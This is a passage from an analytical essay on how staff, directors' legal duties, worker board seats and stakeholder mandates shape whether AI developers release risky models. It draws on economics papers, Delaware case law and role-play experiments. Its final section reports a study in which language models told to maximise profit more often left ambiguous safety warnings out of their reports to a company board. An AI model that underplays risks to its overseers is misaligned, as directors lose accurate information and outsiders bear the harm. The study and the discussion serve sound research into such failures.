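If there is an even chance that the subordinate prefers the other project, his manager does better to follow her information. She then picks the right project 80% of the time, which gives him reason to believe her. He works hard 80% of the time on a project he likes and 40% of the time on one he doesn't, an average of 60%, so the project succeeds 48% of the time (80% of 60%). He is less likely to get the project he wants, but the company comes out ahead because the decisions are so much better.

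At an AI developer, the chief executive's information would include safety test results. The model predicts that a chief executive who is keen to launch will follow those results more closely if her staff are divided about launching. If they are all enthusiastic, she can launch whatever the tests show, and if they are all strongly opposed, she may delay regardless of the results. The effect should be larger while much of the work on safeguards remains, because a few people may be able to launch a finished AI model without everyone else's enthusiasm.

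"Success" here means success for the company. A profitable launch can still harm people outside the company, so the model implies that decision-makers should listen to staff about safety only if safety affects the company's results or they care about it themselves.

A chief executive may also hire people who agree with her. In their 2005 working paper, Landier and colleagues found that she and the owner want the same kind of subordinate when her information is very good or very poor. When its quality is intermediate, she may prefer one who shares her tastes even though the owner would be better off with one who might dissent. Safety tests on new AI models probably provide information of intermediate quality. This is an argument for having the board choose the people who review a release. At OpenAI, the leadership instead appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group.

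Some evidence suggests that companies benefit from independent subordinates. In *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (2005), Landier, Sraer and Thesmar treated executives as independent if they had joined the company before its current chief executive took over. Companies with a smaller share of such executives were less profitable and showed more signs of slack management. But companies that keep their executives may differ in other ways that explain this result, and profitability is a poor guide to whether a company protects outsiders.

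### Staff who care about the company's future

Acharya, Myers and Rajan (2011), in *The Internal Governance of Firms*, use a model to explain why a selfish chief executive who is about to retire would invest in the company's future instead of stripping it of its cash. He needs the help of a younger manager, who works hard to learn the business because she expects to run it one day. If he leaves nothing for her to run, she stops trying and he earns less this year.

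Acharya and colleagues call the younger manager's response "an uncoordinated, even implicit, strike". She doesn't need to complain, resign or organise her co-workers. They also checked whether real companies resemble the model. In large American companies between 1992 and 2008, the other top executives were on average four years younger than the chief executive, and nearly 80% of new chief executives had been among the company's top executives the year before.

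The model predicts that an AI developer's staff will resist a launch that endangers the company's future, such as one the chief executive rushes to raise the share price before selling his shares. Under the model, they have no reason to resist a launch that endangers only outsiders. In the worked example, they would protect the $200bn but not the $1,000bn.

Internal pressure on a chief executive to think about the long term also requires staff who would lose something by leaving. If a researcher can earn just as much elsewhere, she has less reason to care about the state in which her chief executive leaves the company. Acharya and colleagues suggest that internal pressure to think about the long term and discipline rogue units weakened in finance before the 2008 crisis, as partnerships became public companies and employees changed jobs more often.

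Easy movement between AI developers may make a researcher's threat to leave her company more credible, but also give her less reason to care about it. Unvested equity makes the threat less credible and gives her more reason to care about the company.

### Managers and workers against shareholders

Managers and employees may also ally against the owners. Pagano and Volpin (2005), in *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control*, modelled a manager who owns few shares and prefers to avoid effort. He can motivate workers by monitoring them closely or by paying them enough that they don't want to risk their jobs.

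Suppose that working hard costs an employee the equivalent of $10,000. If the manager catches half of the people who slack off, he has to pay her $20,000 more than she could earn elsewhere to keep her working hard. If he catches 80%, he has to pay only $12,500 more. Closer supervision would save the company $7,500 per employee, but a manager with 2% of the shares would get only $150 of that and would have to do all the supervising. He therefore pays the higher wage, and the other shareholders bear most of the cost.

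A buyer who acquired half of the company would gain $3,750 per employee from closer supervision and would probably insist on it. The staff therefore have a good reason to keep the current manager. They can refuse to sell their shares to the buyer or lobby against the takeover, and long-term wage contracts make the company less attractive to buy.

Masulis, Wang and Xie found evidence of alliances between managers and employees. Where employees held substantial voting rights, managers were better protected from takeovers and made acquisitions that reduced the company's value. The employees' support depended on how well managers treated them.

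This theory predicts that an AI developer's staff will defend a chief executive who looks after them, whether or not he is careful about releases. Their support could protect him from impatient shareholders if he wants to delay a model, or from a cautious board if he wants to launch early and the staff will get rich from it. Staff support is therefore weak evidence that his release decisions are safe. Most of OpenAI's staff supported Sam Altman after the board dismissed him as chief executive in 2023, but the case fits the theory imperfectly because that board controlled a nonprofit and major investors also wanted him back.

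### Information and bargaining power

Employees can influence a release by giving the board information it lacks or by leaving the board worse off if it refuses them. The information can help people outside the company even if the employees and the board care only about money.

In the worked example, waiting cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.2%. Suppose the 1% is an average of two cases. There is a one-in-five chance that an important safeguard is broken, in which case the risk is 4.2% now and waiting would cut it to 0.2%. Otherwise the safeguard is sound, the risk is already 0.2%, and waiting would not reduce it.

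A board that cares only about profit and can't tell whether the safeguard works will release, as before. Now suppose that an engineer knows and tells the board. If the safeguard works, the board releases. If it is broken, the board waits, which avoids 4% of $200bn, or $8bn. Outsiders get the full expected benefit of always waiting without anyone becoming more altruistic, and the company has to wait only one time in five.

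The engineer also has a selfish reason to speak up. If the safeguard is broken, waiting costs the employees $0.4bn and avoids an expected loss of $1.6bn. With 5,000 employees, that is an average net gain of $240,000 each. But if she has $2m of unvested equity and thinks her chance of being fired for speaking up is above 12%, she is better off keeping quiet. Each of her colleagues may also hope that someone else will take the risk. Protecting people who report problems could therefore make releases safer without giving employees any control over them.

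Managers may reasonably worry that some warnings are tactical, such as when an engineer exaggerates a danger to get a bigger budget. They could also use this possibility to dismiss a true warning. Argyres and Mui use game theory in *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent* to show that rules requiring dissent to be logical and balanced can help an organisation learn from it while limiting its abuse. An AI developer might ask objectors for test results or a specific way the model could fail, and require managers to answer in writing.

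With a strong rival, waiting costs $40bn, so a board that cares only about profit would release the system even if it knew that the safeguard was broken. Informing the board would not prevent the release, so employees would need a vote, a veto or a credible threat to stop work.

But the company can buy off employees who have bargaining power. In the example without a strong rival or a tip from the engineer, employees who hold 10% of the shares, have a veto and give outsiders a weight of 3% would value waiting $0.16bn more than releasing. The other shareholders gain $2.16bn from releasing, so they could offer the staff a launch bonus of $0.2bn, which the staff would accept, and still be far ahead. The staff would refuse every bonus the shareholders could afford only if they gave outsiders a weight above about 28%. An employee veto might therefore do little for outsiders unless the company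 also has rules against paying staff to launch.

### Who joins and who leaves

People who think building frontier AI is reckless mostly don't apply to frontier developers. Those who do apply may care just as much about strangers but believe the risks are smaller. If an employee thinks three more months of testing would cut the chance of an accident by only 0.3 percentage points, the weight she must give to strangers' welfare before she prefers to wait rises from 1% to about 9%.

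Departures can narrow the range of opinion further. Hirschman warned that voice is "fatally weakened" when the people who care most about quality, or an organisation's most valuable members, leave. Suppose 520 of a developer's 1,000 employees would vote to delay a launch and 480 to go ahead. If 50 of the 520 resign, the remaining staff vote to launch by 480 to 470. Those who left can warn the public, but they no longer see new test results.

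This process could also make some developers more cautious. A company with a reputation for safety may attract worried employees from its rivals, and they may have more influence there than they had before. Whether this reduces overall risk depends on where they go. If they leave the leading developer for a small one, the industry still has as many of them, but fewer are close to the most dangerous releases.

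### When AI does more of the work

Employees can put pressure on a company by withholding effort only if the company needs that effort. In the model of Acharya and colleagues, a chief executive who generates nearly all the cash himself has no reason to keep his subordinates motivated. AI models that write code and run experiments could put the head of an AI developer in much the same position. OpenAI's staff already use GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent.

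Suppose that half of a developer's staff threaten to walk out unless it delays a launch by three months, at a cost of $4bn. If a walkout would set back the next model by six months and cost $8bn, the chief executive should agree to the delay. If AI could do most of the absent staff's work, so that a walkout would delay the model by only six weeks and cost $2bn, she should launch and let them walk out. Automation could also reduce what employees know. If AI runs the tests and summarises the results, fewer people may be able to notice that a safeguard has failed.

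The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much leverage employees have lost. Writing code may be the easiest part of the work to replace, and a developer whose AI writes nearly all its code might still come to a halt without the people who decide what to build and check whether it works. A more useful measure would be how much a project slows down when particular people leave.

The remaining experts could even become harder to replace. If 100 people and a lot of AI do the work that once took 1,000 people, each person is responsible for roughly ten times as much. A replacement would have to learn a larger job, perhaps with fewer junior posts to train in. A hundred people can also agree on a demand more easily than a thousand can. If ten of them quit together, the company may have nobody left who can tell whether its next model is safe to release.

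## Legal duties of directors and how directors use their discretion

Corporate law gives an AI developer's directors a great deal of freedom to delay a launch when experts warn them about a weak safeguard, and nearly as much freedom to go ahead despite the warning. Shareholders would lose money from a delay, but a lawsuit over it would probably fail.

Delaware law matters most because most large American companies are incorporated there. Anthropic, OpenAI's business arm and Alphabet are Delaware companies, although they are based in California.

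### Ordinary companies in Delaware

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith and not for their own benefit. When a shareholder challenges a decision, the court presumes under the business judgment rule that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholder rebuts this presumption, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise.

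In the worked example, waiting three months costs a developer $4bn and saves its shareholders an expected $1.6bn. A board could still choose to wait, on the grounds that an accident would also drive away customers and provoke harsh regulation. It would not have to prove that these benefits made up the difference. To win a lawsuit over the decision, a shareholder would need evidence that, for instance, the directors never looked at the test results or had a stake in a rival. Most large companies' charters also excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

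The same presumption protects a board that studied the results and launched anyway. The law therefore generally doesn't force AI developers to release dangerous models for profit, but the duty of care is also unlikely to stop a release.

Directors have less freedom if they openly pursue something other than shareholders' interests. The controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising website, wanted to preserve its community culture and had adopted a poison pill against eBay, a minority shareholder. In 2010 a Delaware judge, William Chandler, struck it down. He wrote that directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for shareholders, and that the "Inc." after its name "has to mean at least that". *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) also quotes Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who concluded that directors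 may consider other groups only as a means to shareholders' welfare.

The legal risk of delaying deployment therefore depends largely on the reason directors give. They can safely say that an accident could ruin the company, but they risk a lawsuit if they say they are protecting strangers at shareholders' expense. A competent lawyer will usually advise them to give the first reason, though it becomes less believable if a strong rival has raised the cost of waiting to $40bn.

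The duty to shareholders is strictest when a board sells the company for cash. In 1985 the directors of Revlon, a cosmetics company, favoured one bidder partly because it had promised to protect the company's lenders. Delaware's Supreme Court held that once a sale was inevitable, the directors had to get the best price for shareholders. The directors of an ordinary AI developer could not accept a lower cash bid merely because the bidder would test the developer's models more carefully.

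### The duty to monitor

Directors also can't avoid liability by staying uninformed. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision, they act in bad faith if they don't try to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or if they knowingly ignore the one they have, though plaintiffs rarely win these cases.

One exception involved Blue Bell, which made little besides ice cream. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it, so Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that a shareholder could sue the directors. Two years later a lower court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The directors settled for $237.5m.

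Dangerous capabilities are arguably as central a risk for a frontier AI developer as listeria is for an ice-cream maker. The developer's directors would be unwise not to ask for regular reports on safety tests, and an employee who wants the board to see a bad result can remind managers that directors have a duty to monitor such risks.

But the duty to monitor mainly requires directors to stay informed. A board that hears a warning, discusses it and launches anyway has probably complied. The successful claims also involved industries with detailed safety laws. In 2009, a Delaware court refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for misjudging a business risk after shareholders sued over mortgage losses. A claim over an AI model would be harder to win if no law had set a standard for its safety. Any money recovered also goes to the company instead of the victims, because shareholders bring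 these cases on the company's behalf. Boeing received the settlement in its case, and the passengers' families had to sue separately.

### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both PBCs, with special arrangements of their own on top. The Delaware statute works like this:

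1. The company names one or more public benefits in its charter.
2. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.
3. The statute gives no weights. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a choice that a person of sound judgment could approve.
4. At least every two years, the company reports to its shareholders on how it has pursued the benefit. It need not publish the report unless its charter requires this.
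5. Shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty if they own at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2m are enough if that is less than 2%.

A PBC's board could therefore announce that it was delaying a model to protect third parties at its shareholders' expense. It should also be able to sell the company to a more careful buyer at a lower price. But it could also lawfully launch early to benefit users, and this kind of freedom worried Tirole and Jensen. In effect, a PBC's directors choose the weight λ that Hart and Zingales left to shareholders.

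Employees and the public cannot sue over how directors balance competing interests. The statute gives that right only to shareholders and states that directors owe no duty to others based on their interest in the public benefit. Without this limit, almost anyone could sue a company whose products affect hundreds of millions of people, though the limit may look perverse in a law about public benefit.

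An employee who owns shares can sue as a shareholder. If the developer in the worked example is private, she and her allies need shares worth $4bn, which is a fifth of all the shares its staff own. If it is listed, a senior engineer with $2m of vested shares could sue alone. A stock-market listing would therefore make this right far easier to use, even though people usually expect a listing to make a company more commercial.

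Shareholders' right to sue over how directors balance the interests of investors and the public may not achieve much. Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict of interest for directors, and they will rarely have to pay damages for getting the balance wrong. Investors can also use the right to complain that a board has been too generous to the public. There seems to be no decided case in which shareholders used it to make a company more careful.

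Shareholders can also drop the public purpose by a simple majority vote, unless the charter requires a larger one. Elon Musk's xAI started as a PBC under Nevada's similar law and gave up that status in 2024.

No study shows that PBC status has changed the release of an AI model. An ordinary company's board can also delay a model and justify the delay as being in the company's interests, so it is hard to find a decision that only a PBC could have made.

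### Directors' duties in other countries

Ahern (2026), in *Directors' duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence*, compares the duties of directors in countries whose company law descends from Britain's. She focuses on companies that adopt AI and what they owe to staff whose jobs it might replace. She explicitly excludes AI developers and does not study the harm their models could do to outsiders. Her comparison is still useful here because the same general duties would apply to a developer's board.

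| Model | Countries | How directors may or must treat employees' interests |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder primacy | Australia, Ireland, South Africa | The statute does not mention them, but directors may consider them |
| Enlightened shareholder value | United Kingdom | Directors must "have regard to" them while promoting the company's success for its shareholders |
| Stakeholder-friendly | Canada, New Zealand | The statute expressly allows directors to consider them |
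| Stakeholder value | India | Directors must act in the best interests of employees, the community and shareholders, and protect the environment |

The laws differ less in practice than they appear to in the table. India's law does not rank the groups, so directors still have to decide which group should lose when interests conflict. New Zealand's government proposes to remove its 2023 amendment on the grounds that directors could already consider other groups.

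Courts are reluctant to interfere under any of these models. When the environmental group ClientEarth challenged the climate strategy of Shell's directors, English judges treated how the directors weighed competing considerations as a commercial decision. Employees usually cannot sue for breach of the duty. Ahern notes that South Africa lets trade unions and employee representatives sue on the company's behalf, and that Canadian courts may allow any "proper person" to do so. These claimants would still have to persuade a judge to overrule the board.

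Judges are less forgiving of directors who hide problems. In one of Ahern's examples, the head of a board's technology committee knows from an audit that an AI system has problems, but doesn't tell the other directors before they approve its wider use. A court could find that this director had acted in bad faith. The same reasoning should apply to a director of an AI developer who conceals a failed safety test. The treatment of concealment is probably the most useful part of this law for preventing a dangerous release.

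### Seats for workers

Some countries go beyond directors' duties and let workers choose some of the directors.

| Country | Companies covered | Workers' seats |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | More than 500 employees | One third of the supervisory board |
| Germany | More than 2,000 employees | Half of the supervisory board; the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, has a casting vote |
| France | At least 1,000 employees in France or 5,000 worldwide | One director, or two if the board has more than eight members |
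| China | At least 300 employees | At least one director, unless the company has a board of supervisors that includes workers |

These laws cover almost none of the leading AI developers. An American company's German subsidiary may need worker representatives, but they would oversee the subsidiary, not the parent company that decides on releases. The French rule applies to the traditional form of public company. Mistral, France's best-known developer, was set up as a simplified joint-stock company, a form the rule does not cover.

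China's rule has the widest reach among AI developers. The country's revised Company Law, adopted in December 2023, took effect in July 2024. The rule should cover Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, which is a Chinese joint-stock company with several hundred employees. Alibaba's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, so the rule can apply only to its Chinese subsidiaries. Companies can also comply by giving workers a third of the seats on a board of supervisors, which monitors directors and managers but does not run the business. Staff choose their representatives through a congress or similar body, usually with the official trade union involved, so these representatives may be less independent than their German counterparts.

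No study connects any of these board seats to the release of an AI model. Researchers have measured how such seats affect other decisions, mostly in Germany, where workers have had them for decades.

### What directors do with their discretion

Most of these laws leave the decision to directors, so it matters how directors behave when they are free to help other groups. Differences between American state laws provide something close to an experiment on this. During the hostile takeovers of the 1980s and 1990s, more than 30 states, but not Delaware, passed constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider employees, customers, communities and others when they sell the company.

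In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021) examined all 110 private-equity purchases of sizeable public companies under such a statute between 2000 and 2019, across 17 states. Private-equity firms seek high returns, often by cutting costs, so directors who cared about employees had good reason to ask for protection for them.

The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, who received well above the previous share price, and for executives, who often got extra payments and a promise of continued employment. But the directors generally obtained nothing for workers, customers, suppliers, creditors or the environment. An early version of the study found that in 95% of the deals they had negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire people, according to Agenda (2020), a news service for company directors. In the few deals that did include a limit, employees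 had no right to enforce it. Some buyers made vague promises to keep the headquarters where it was or to continue local philanthropy.

Bebchuk and colleagues considered whether directors might have been unsure what the statutes allowed, or afraid that shareholders would reject the deal. They concluded that the most likely explanation was that directors gained nothing by protecting anyone else. They also found much the same in a large sample of sales to other kinds of buyer.

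The study includes only companies that were sold, so it leaves out any board that turned a buyer away to protect its workers. A sale is also an unusually clear conflict between shareholders and employees, because every dollar the buyer sets aside for employees can come out of the price. Directors might agree more readily to delay an AI model when the delay also protects shareholders.

Directors' pay also gives them a reason not to wait, but perhaps a weaker one than critics suppose. Bebchuk and Tallarita report that in 2018 the median outside director of a company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms received about $105,000 in cash and $167,000 in shares. Suppose a director holds $1m of shares in the $200bn developer. Waiting would cost her 2% of that, or $20,000, and save her an expected $8,000, so she would be $12,000 worse off. Many people would give up $12,000 to avoid $8bn of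 expected harm to strangers. A chief executive with 1% of the company would be $24m worse off, which would be harder to accept. The outside director has more reason to worry about her seat than her shares, since shareholders decide whether she stays on the board.

### The Business Roundtable's promise

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, announced that companies should deliver value to all their stakeholders. The heads of 181 companies signed its statement, and several newspapers called it a turning point.

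Bebchuk and Tallarita asked 173 signatory companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the chief executive and only one said the board. Boards normally vote on major changes of strategy, so this suggests that few executives expected to change anything. The Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, largely agreed, saying that most signatories believed they already ran their companies this way and so didn't need board approval.

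Bebchuk and Tallarita also read the companies' governance guidelines. Among 20 companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's own board, ten revised their guidelines in the following year or so. Only S&P Global added anything about the company's purpose, and it presented concern for other groups as a way to benefit shareholders.

This evidence comes from company documents, and a company could treat people better without rewriting its guidelines. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, examined conduct instead. They compared 141 listed signatories with other companies, weighted to resemble them in size and industry, and used a database of penalties from more than 50 federal agencies. The signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often, and their carbon emissions were no lower and sometimes higher. They also spent more on lobbying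 and received more government subsidies. Their record did not improve relative to other companies after they signed, although the study followed them for only a year or two.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion. They found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and had higher environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found higher scores, but argued that companies earn them mostly by disclosing a lot about themselves. Penalties are a more convincing measure of harm, though they depend on what inspectors happen to find. The Russian result is harder to dismiss, since leaving a country can be expensive. But companies made that decision very publicly and under intense pressure, while an AI developer's choice to run three more months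 of tests may attract no attention.

In reply to these studies, the stakeholder theorist Colin Mayer of Oxford University argues that directors in the buyouts were following habits formed under shareholder-centred law, and that a binding duty to other groups would create new habits. Strine also blames the failure of constituency statutes partly on their wording, since most say that directors "may" consider other groups, not that they "shall".

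Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that directors behaved no differently under statutes that required them to consider groups other than shareholders. The most recent deals protected those groups no better, despite years of speeches about stakeholders. This counts against the view of Mayer and Strine, who expect a duty to change behaviour even if courts rarely enforce it. It doesn't rule out slower change, and people who join the board of an AI developer with a public mission may differ from those who sell a company to a private-equity firm. But anyone who relies on that difference should be able to point to a costly decision that such a board has made.

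### Permission and power

Constituency statutes and the Roundtable's statement allowed directors to help groups other than shareholders, but gave those groups no way to make directors do so. Unlike shareholders, employees and outsiders cannot vote directors out or sue them over a launch unless they also own shares.

Shivaram Rajgopal, one of the researchers who studied the signatories, makes a similar complaint in an article from Columbia Business School. If nobody can hold companies to their commitments, he asks, "then why bother with it?" He thinks the best remaining option is for customers to punish companies that break their word, as they did when they boycotted Nike over child labour. This would work poorly for deployment risk, because customers may be happy with a model that endangers other people.

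Directors of a PBC have a duty to consider outsiders, but only shareholders can enforce it, so the duty gives directors permission to protect outsiders more than it gives outsiders power. German workers have power because they choose directors who vote. On a supervisory board of 20, the chair can break a tie against the ten worker representatives, but they win if they persuade one shareholder representative. German law also requires the supervisory board to specify some kinds of decision that managers cannot take without its consent. A German AI developer's board could include the release of dangerous models, which would give worker representatives a direct vote on those releases.

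Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that this would work for stakeholders in general. Someone would have to decide how many seats each group deserved, and customers or local communities would struggle to organise an election. A board of rival delegates might also reach deadlock, or a majority might ignore the rest. Deadlock would be less of a drawback when the board is deciding whether to release a dangerous model, if the rules kept the model unreleased until the board agreed. Elections are a harder problem, at least for the people a model might harm, most of whom don't know they are at risk. Somebody else would have to choose a director for them, and whoever did so would hold the power.

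## Experiments on decision-makers given a profit or a stakeholder mandate

The directors who sold companies under constituency statutes differed in their pay, their lawyers and the bids they received, so it is hard to isolate the effect of their legal duties. A researcher can isolate it better in an experiment by giving several boards the same dangerous product and the same facts, telling some to serve shareholders and others to serve everyone affected, and comparing what they decide.

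J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor at the Wharton School (not the Armstrong who modelled the AI race), ran such an experiment with almost 2,000 people from ten countries, described in *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977). Most were management students, and some were executives on training courses.

### A board with a dangerous drug

Each group of seven played the board of Upjohn, an American drug company, and had 45 minutes to decide what to do about an antibiotic called Panalba. Armstrong based the case on a real dispute from 1969 and made up some details. In the case, Panalba brought in $18m a year, about 12% of the company's American income. Scientists estimated that it caused 14 to 22 deaths a year, which were unnecessary because competitors sold equally good drugs at about the same price without the serious side effects. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned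 to ban it. The players also read that bad publicity was extremely unlikely to hurt Upjohn's other products in the long run.

The board could:

- recall the drug immediately and destroy it
- stop making it but sell what was left
- stop promoting it but supply doctors who asked for it
- keep marketing it until the ban took effect
- keep marketing it and use legal and political means to prevent the ban.

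In a separate questionnaire, 97% of 71 people called the last option socially irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have chosen it if they were chairman. But when 57 groups played the role of the board without instructions about whose interests to serve, 79% chose it and none recalled the drug.

Armstrong then varied the instructions. Some players read that the board had resolved in 1950 to maximise profits for shareholders, and saw what each option would cost shareholders. Others read that it had resolved to consider all the groups that contribute to the company, including employees, customers and the local community. In another version, he gave employees, customers, suppliers and the local community one representative each on the board. Players in both stakeholder versions saw what each option would cost shareholders, customers and employees.

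| Board | Groups | Recalled the drug | Chose a middle option | Fought the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated duty | 57 | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Duty to shareholders | 41 | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Duty to all stakeholders, losses shown | 57 | 12% | 65% | 23% |
| Stakeholder representatives, losses shown | 59 | 29% | 49% | 22% |

An explicit duty to shareholders made almost no difference, presumably because most players already assumed that a director's job was to serve shareholders. Yet of the 268 players who answered a questionnaire beforehand, 76% said that as managers they would serve all stakeholders. People who join an AI developer's board with a sincere concern for safety could also behave differently once in the role.

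The stakeholder boards behaved much better, but most still didn't recall the drug. A recall would cost shareholders $20m, employees $2m and customers nothing. Fighting the ban would cost shareholders $4m, employees $0.2m and customers $33.8m, mostly through deaths and illnesses. In the model of Hart and Zingales, a board gives the losses of customers and employees a weight of λ relative to shareholders' losses. Such a board should recall the drug if λ is above about 0.52 and fight the ban if λ is below about 0.48. Between those values, it should stop production and sell the remaining stock. The other two middle options are never best. The many boards that chose a middle option were probably compromising between their members' preferences. A divided board at an AI developer might likewise agree on a limited release when either a full launch or a delay would be better.

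### Duty, information and membership

The stakeholder boards differed from the others in up to three ways: their duty, their information and their members. The experiment only partly separates the effects of these differences.

Armstrong tested the effect of information alone by comparing boards with no stated duty, 30 of which saw only shareholders' losses and 24 of which saw everyone's. The boards that saw everyone's losses acted slightly less responsibly, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few boards, he could have missed a modest benefit.

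He had hoped that the figures would work like the victim's cries in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, but dollar losses are a much weaker reminder that somebody will get hurt. Milgram's subjects believed that they were giving a stranger electric shocks. About a third stopped when they could hear the victim, and two-thirds stopped when the victim was in the same room.

Armstrong writes that neither the new duty nor the new information worked without the other, but he gives no figures for boards that had the duty but did not see everyone's losses. The experiment is therefore evidence for combining the two, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the duty.

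Changing the boards' membership affected the share that fought the ban about as much as changing their duty did. About 17 of 59 boards with representatives recalled the drug, compared with 7 of 57 without them. Armstrong found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of board overall, although the gap in recalls alone is borderline. The representatives, who held no shares, replaced four insiders, including the man who had launched Panalba as president and two executives with large shareholdings. Removing people with a stake in the drug may have mattered as much as adding representatives.

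The experiment offers little support for putting *employees* on the board. The employee representative was told that a ban would eliminate about 200 of the company's 5,000 jobs and that the staff would be unhappy. Employees would also lose $1.8m more from a recall than from fighting the ban. The customers' representative, by contrast, had reviewed the evidence against the drug and accepted it. She probably pushed harder for a recall, but Armstrong reports only the groups' decisions, not who argued for what.

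Panalba's victims were the company's customers. The stakeholder resolution required directors to consider only the company's stakeholders and not to serve "the common good or society in general". Directors who followed it to the letter would ignore the victims of an attack on a distant power grid, unless those victims were customers.

### Objections to the experiment

Upjohn thought the FDA was wrong. *The Case of the Detrimental Drug* (Armstrong, 1980) reprints a letter in which a company spokesman wrote that about 30 countries allowed general use of the drug and that their regulators were as competent as the FDA. The players could hardly reach the same conclusion, because they had read in their briefing that impartial experts agreed on the danger. A real board that fights a ban may believe that its product is safe. When an AI developer's directors disagree about a launch, they will often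 disagree about whether the safeguards work, and a duty to stakeholders doesn't resolve that disagreement.

Armstrong also published the case in a magazine for company directors and asked for comments, but few readers replied. David McLaughlin, the head of the lawnmower maker Toro, declined to choose an option, saying a manager would need much more information. Dennis Livadas, a lawyer, would have kept selling the drug until the ban. Much like Friedman, he argued that directors should seek profit and leave protecting the public to the government. That argument does not excuse the groups that fought the ban, because they were trying to stop the government from protecting the public.

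The paper lists 319 groups, but its tables of decisions cover only 214, and it doesn't account for the other 105. Armstrong ran about 40% of the sessions himself, which could have influenced the players, although boards with no stated duty made much the same decisions when someone else ran the session.

Armstrong and Green (2012) argued in *Effects of corporate social responsibility and irresponsibility policies* that government mandates for corporate responsibility make irresponsible decisions more likely. They favoured voluntary codes that require fair treatment of stakeholders, along with accounts of how decisions affect each group. In the role-play, the board had adopted its stakeholder duty voluntarily, so the results are better evidence for a voluntary code than for a legal duty.

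### When an AI model reports to the board

Directors rarely read raw test results. If an AI developer uses its models to summarise them, the instructions given to those models could affect what directors and staff hear before anyone has considered whose interests to serve. Eric So (2026) tested this in *The Profit Alignment Problem* with eight language models from different companies, including OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. All are older or smaller than today's most capable models.

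Each model acted as a financial assistant reporting to the finance chief and board of a fictional maker of cleaning products. It read one document that contained an ambiguous warning and an in-house expert's reassurance. In one of these documents, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters, but the total was still below the level at which the company normally told its board. The others described a cluster of near-accidents on one shift and a cleaning product on the border between two hazard classes.

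The experiment had 3,600 trials, 50 for each combination of document, instruction and model. In a third of the trials, the model had no stated objective. In another third, its primary objective was to maximise profitability, with a reminder not to escalate routine matters or miss serious risks. In the remaining third, it had the same instructions plus a list of the consequences of both mistakes.

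The eight models tested recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials without an objective, 60.5% with the profit objective, and 66.0% when the instructions also listed the costs. Three AI models, including one of the eight, judged the answers. By their count, the profit objective raised the share of answers that accepted the expert's reassurance and took no action by 6.8 percentage points, or 5.4 with the costs listed. The tested models acknowledged the danger in over 99% of their written reasoning, but they rated it as less severe when they had a profit objective.

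Models varied widely around this average. The share of dismissive answers rose by about 21 points for o4-mini and hardly at all for Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3. In a small preliminary test, o4-mini's increase fell to about 3 points when the model reasoned for longer. A developer could therefore reduce the problem by testing models for it before relying on their summaries.

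The effect appeared only when the evidence was ambiguous. According to So, every model escalated a clear and serious danger, such as an immediate fire-safety violation, whatever the model's objective. The paper gives no figures for this. Release decisions often depend on ambiguous evidence, but the experiment does not show that the answers given under a profit objective were wrong. Competent reviewers could have decided either way on these documents, and directors who hear about every small anomaly may stop paying attention.

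In 3,240 further trials, four of the models received other objectives, without the reminder about the two kinds of mistake:

| Objective | Change in dismissive answers, compared with no objective |
|---|---|
| Maximise growth, or maximise efficiency | +9.7 points each |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 points |
| Use sound business judgment | +7.2 points |
| Serve stakeholders | +6.4 points (just short of statistical significance) |
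| Pursue profit and safety | +6.4 points (just short of statistical significance) |
| Pursue safety only | +0.6 points |

In So's view, these results show that models dismiss risks when their objective favours profit. Alternatively, the models may treat such documents as safety checks by default and become less strict when given any broader goal. "Sound business judgment" is hardly an instruction to dismiss risks, and the safety objective made the models no more careful than having no objective. Under either explanation, a public benefit corporation could tell its models to balance everyone's interests and still receive fewer warnings. It would do better to instruct the models that summarise safety tests to consider only safety, and to let directors and staff read the original results.

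In the worked example with the engineer, a safeguard has a one-in-five chance of being broken, and the board waits if it finds out. Suppose the board relies on an AI summary and hears about a broken safeguard 74.4% of the time without a profit objective and 60.5% of the time with one. The difference adds $1.1bn to the expected harm to outsiders. It also costs shareholders about $0.1bn, because they too would have wanted to wait. These rates come from a fictional cleaning company, so the amounts are only illustrative, but they show that a profit instruction can harm the shareholders it is meant to benefit if it keeps bad news from the board.

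The scenario was very simple. Each model read a single document, whereas a real assistant would see many documents and answer follow-up questions. In a real workplace, an engineer who noticed that her warning was missing from the summary could also complain.

### People who give up money to avoid harm

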